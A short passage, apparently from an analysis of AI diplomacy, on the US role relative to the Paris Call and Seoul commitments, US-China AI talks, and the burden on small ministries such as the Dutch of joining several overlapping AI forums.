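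The US government's position probably matters more than the number of countries involved. It supported the Seoul commitments in 2024 but did not sign the Paris Call, and most of the companies concerned are American. Edelman expected US-China talks to stay at the centre of AI diplomacy because those two countries have the most to gain and lose. Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 to restart an official dialogue on AI. If that dialogue produces an agreement on cyberattacks or biological weapons, most other countries will have had no part in it, whichever forum they belong to.

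Governments usually respond by joining several forums. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, the Finnish-Norwegian call in September and the Paris Call in November. Five of the nine countries behind the Paris Call had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. A Dutch ministry can follow all of these, but each new forum gives a small ministry more drafts to read and more flights to pay for, and can leave it less time to prepare for any of them.
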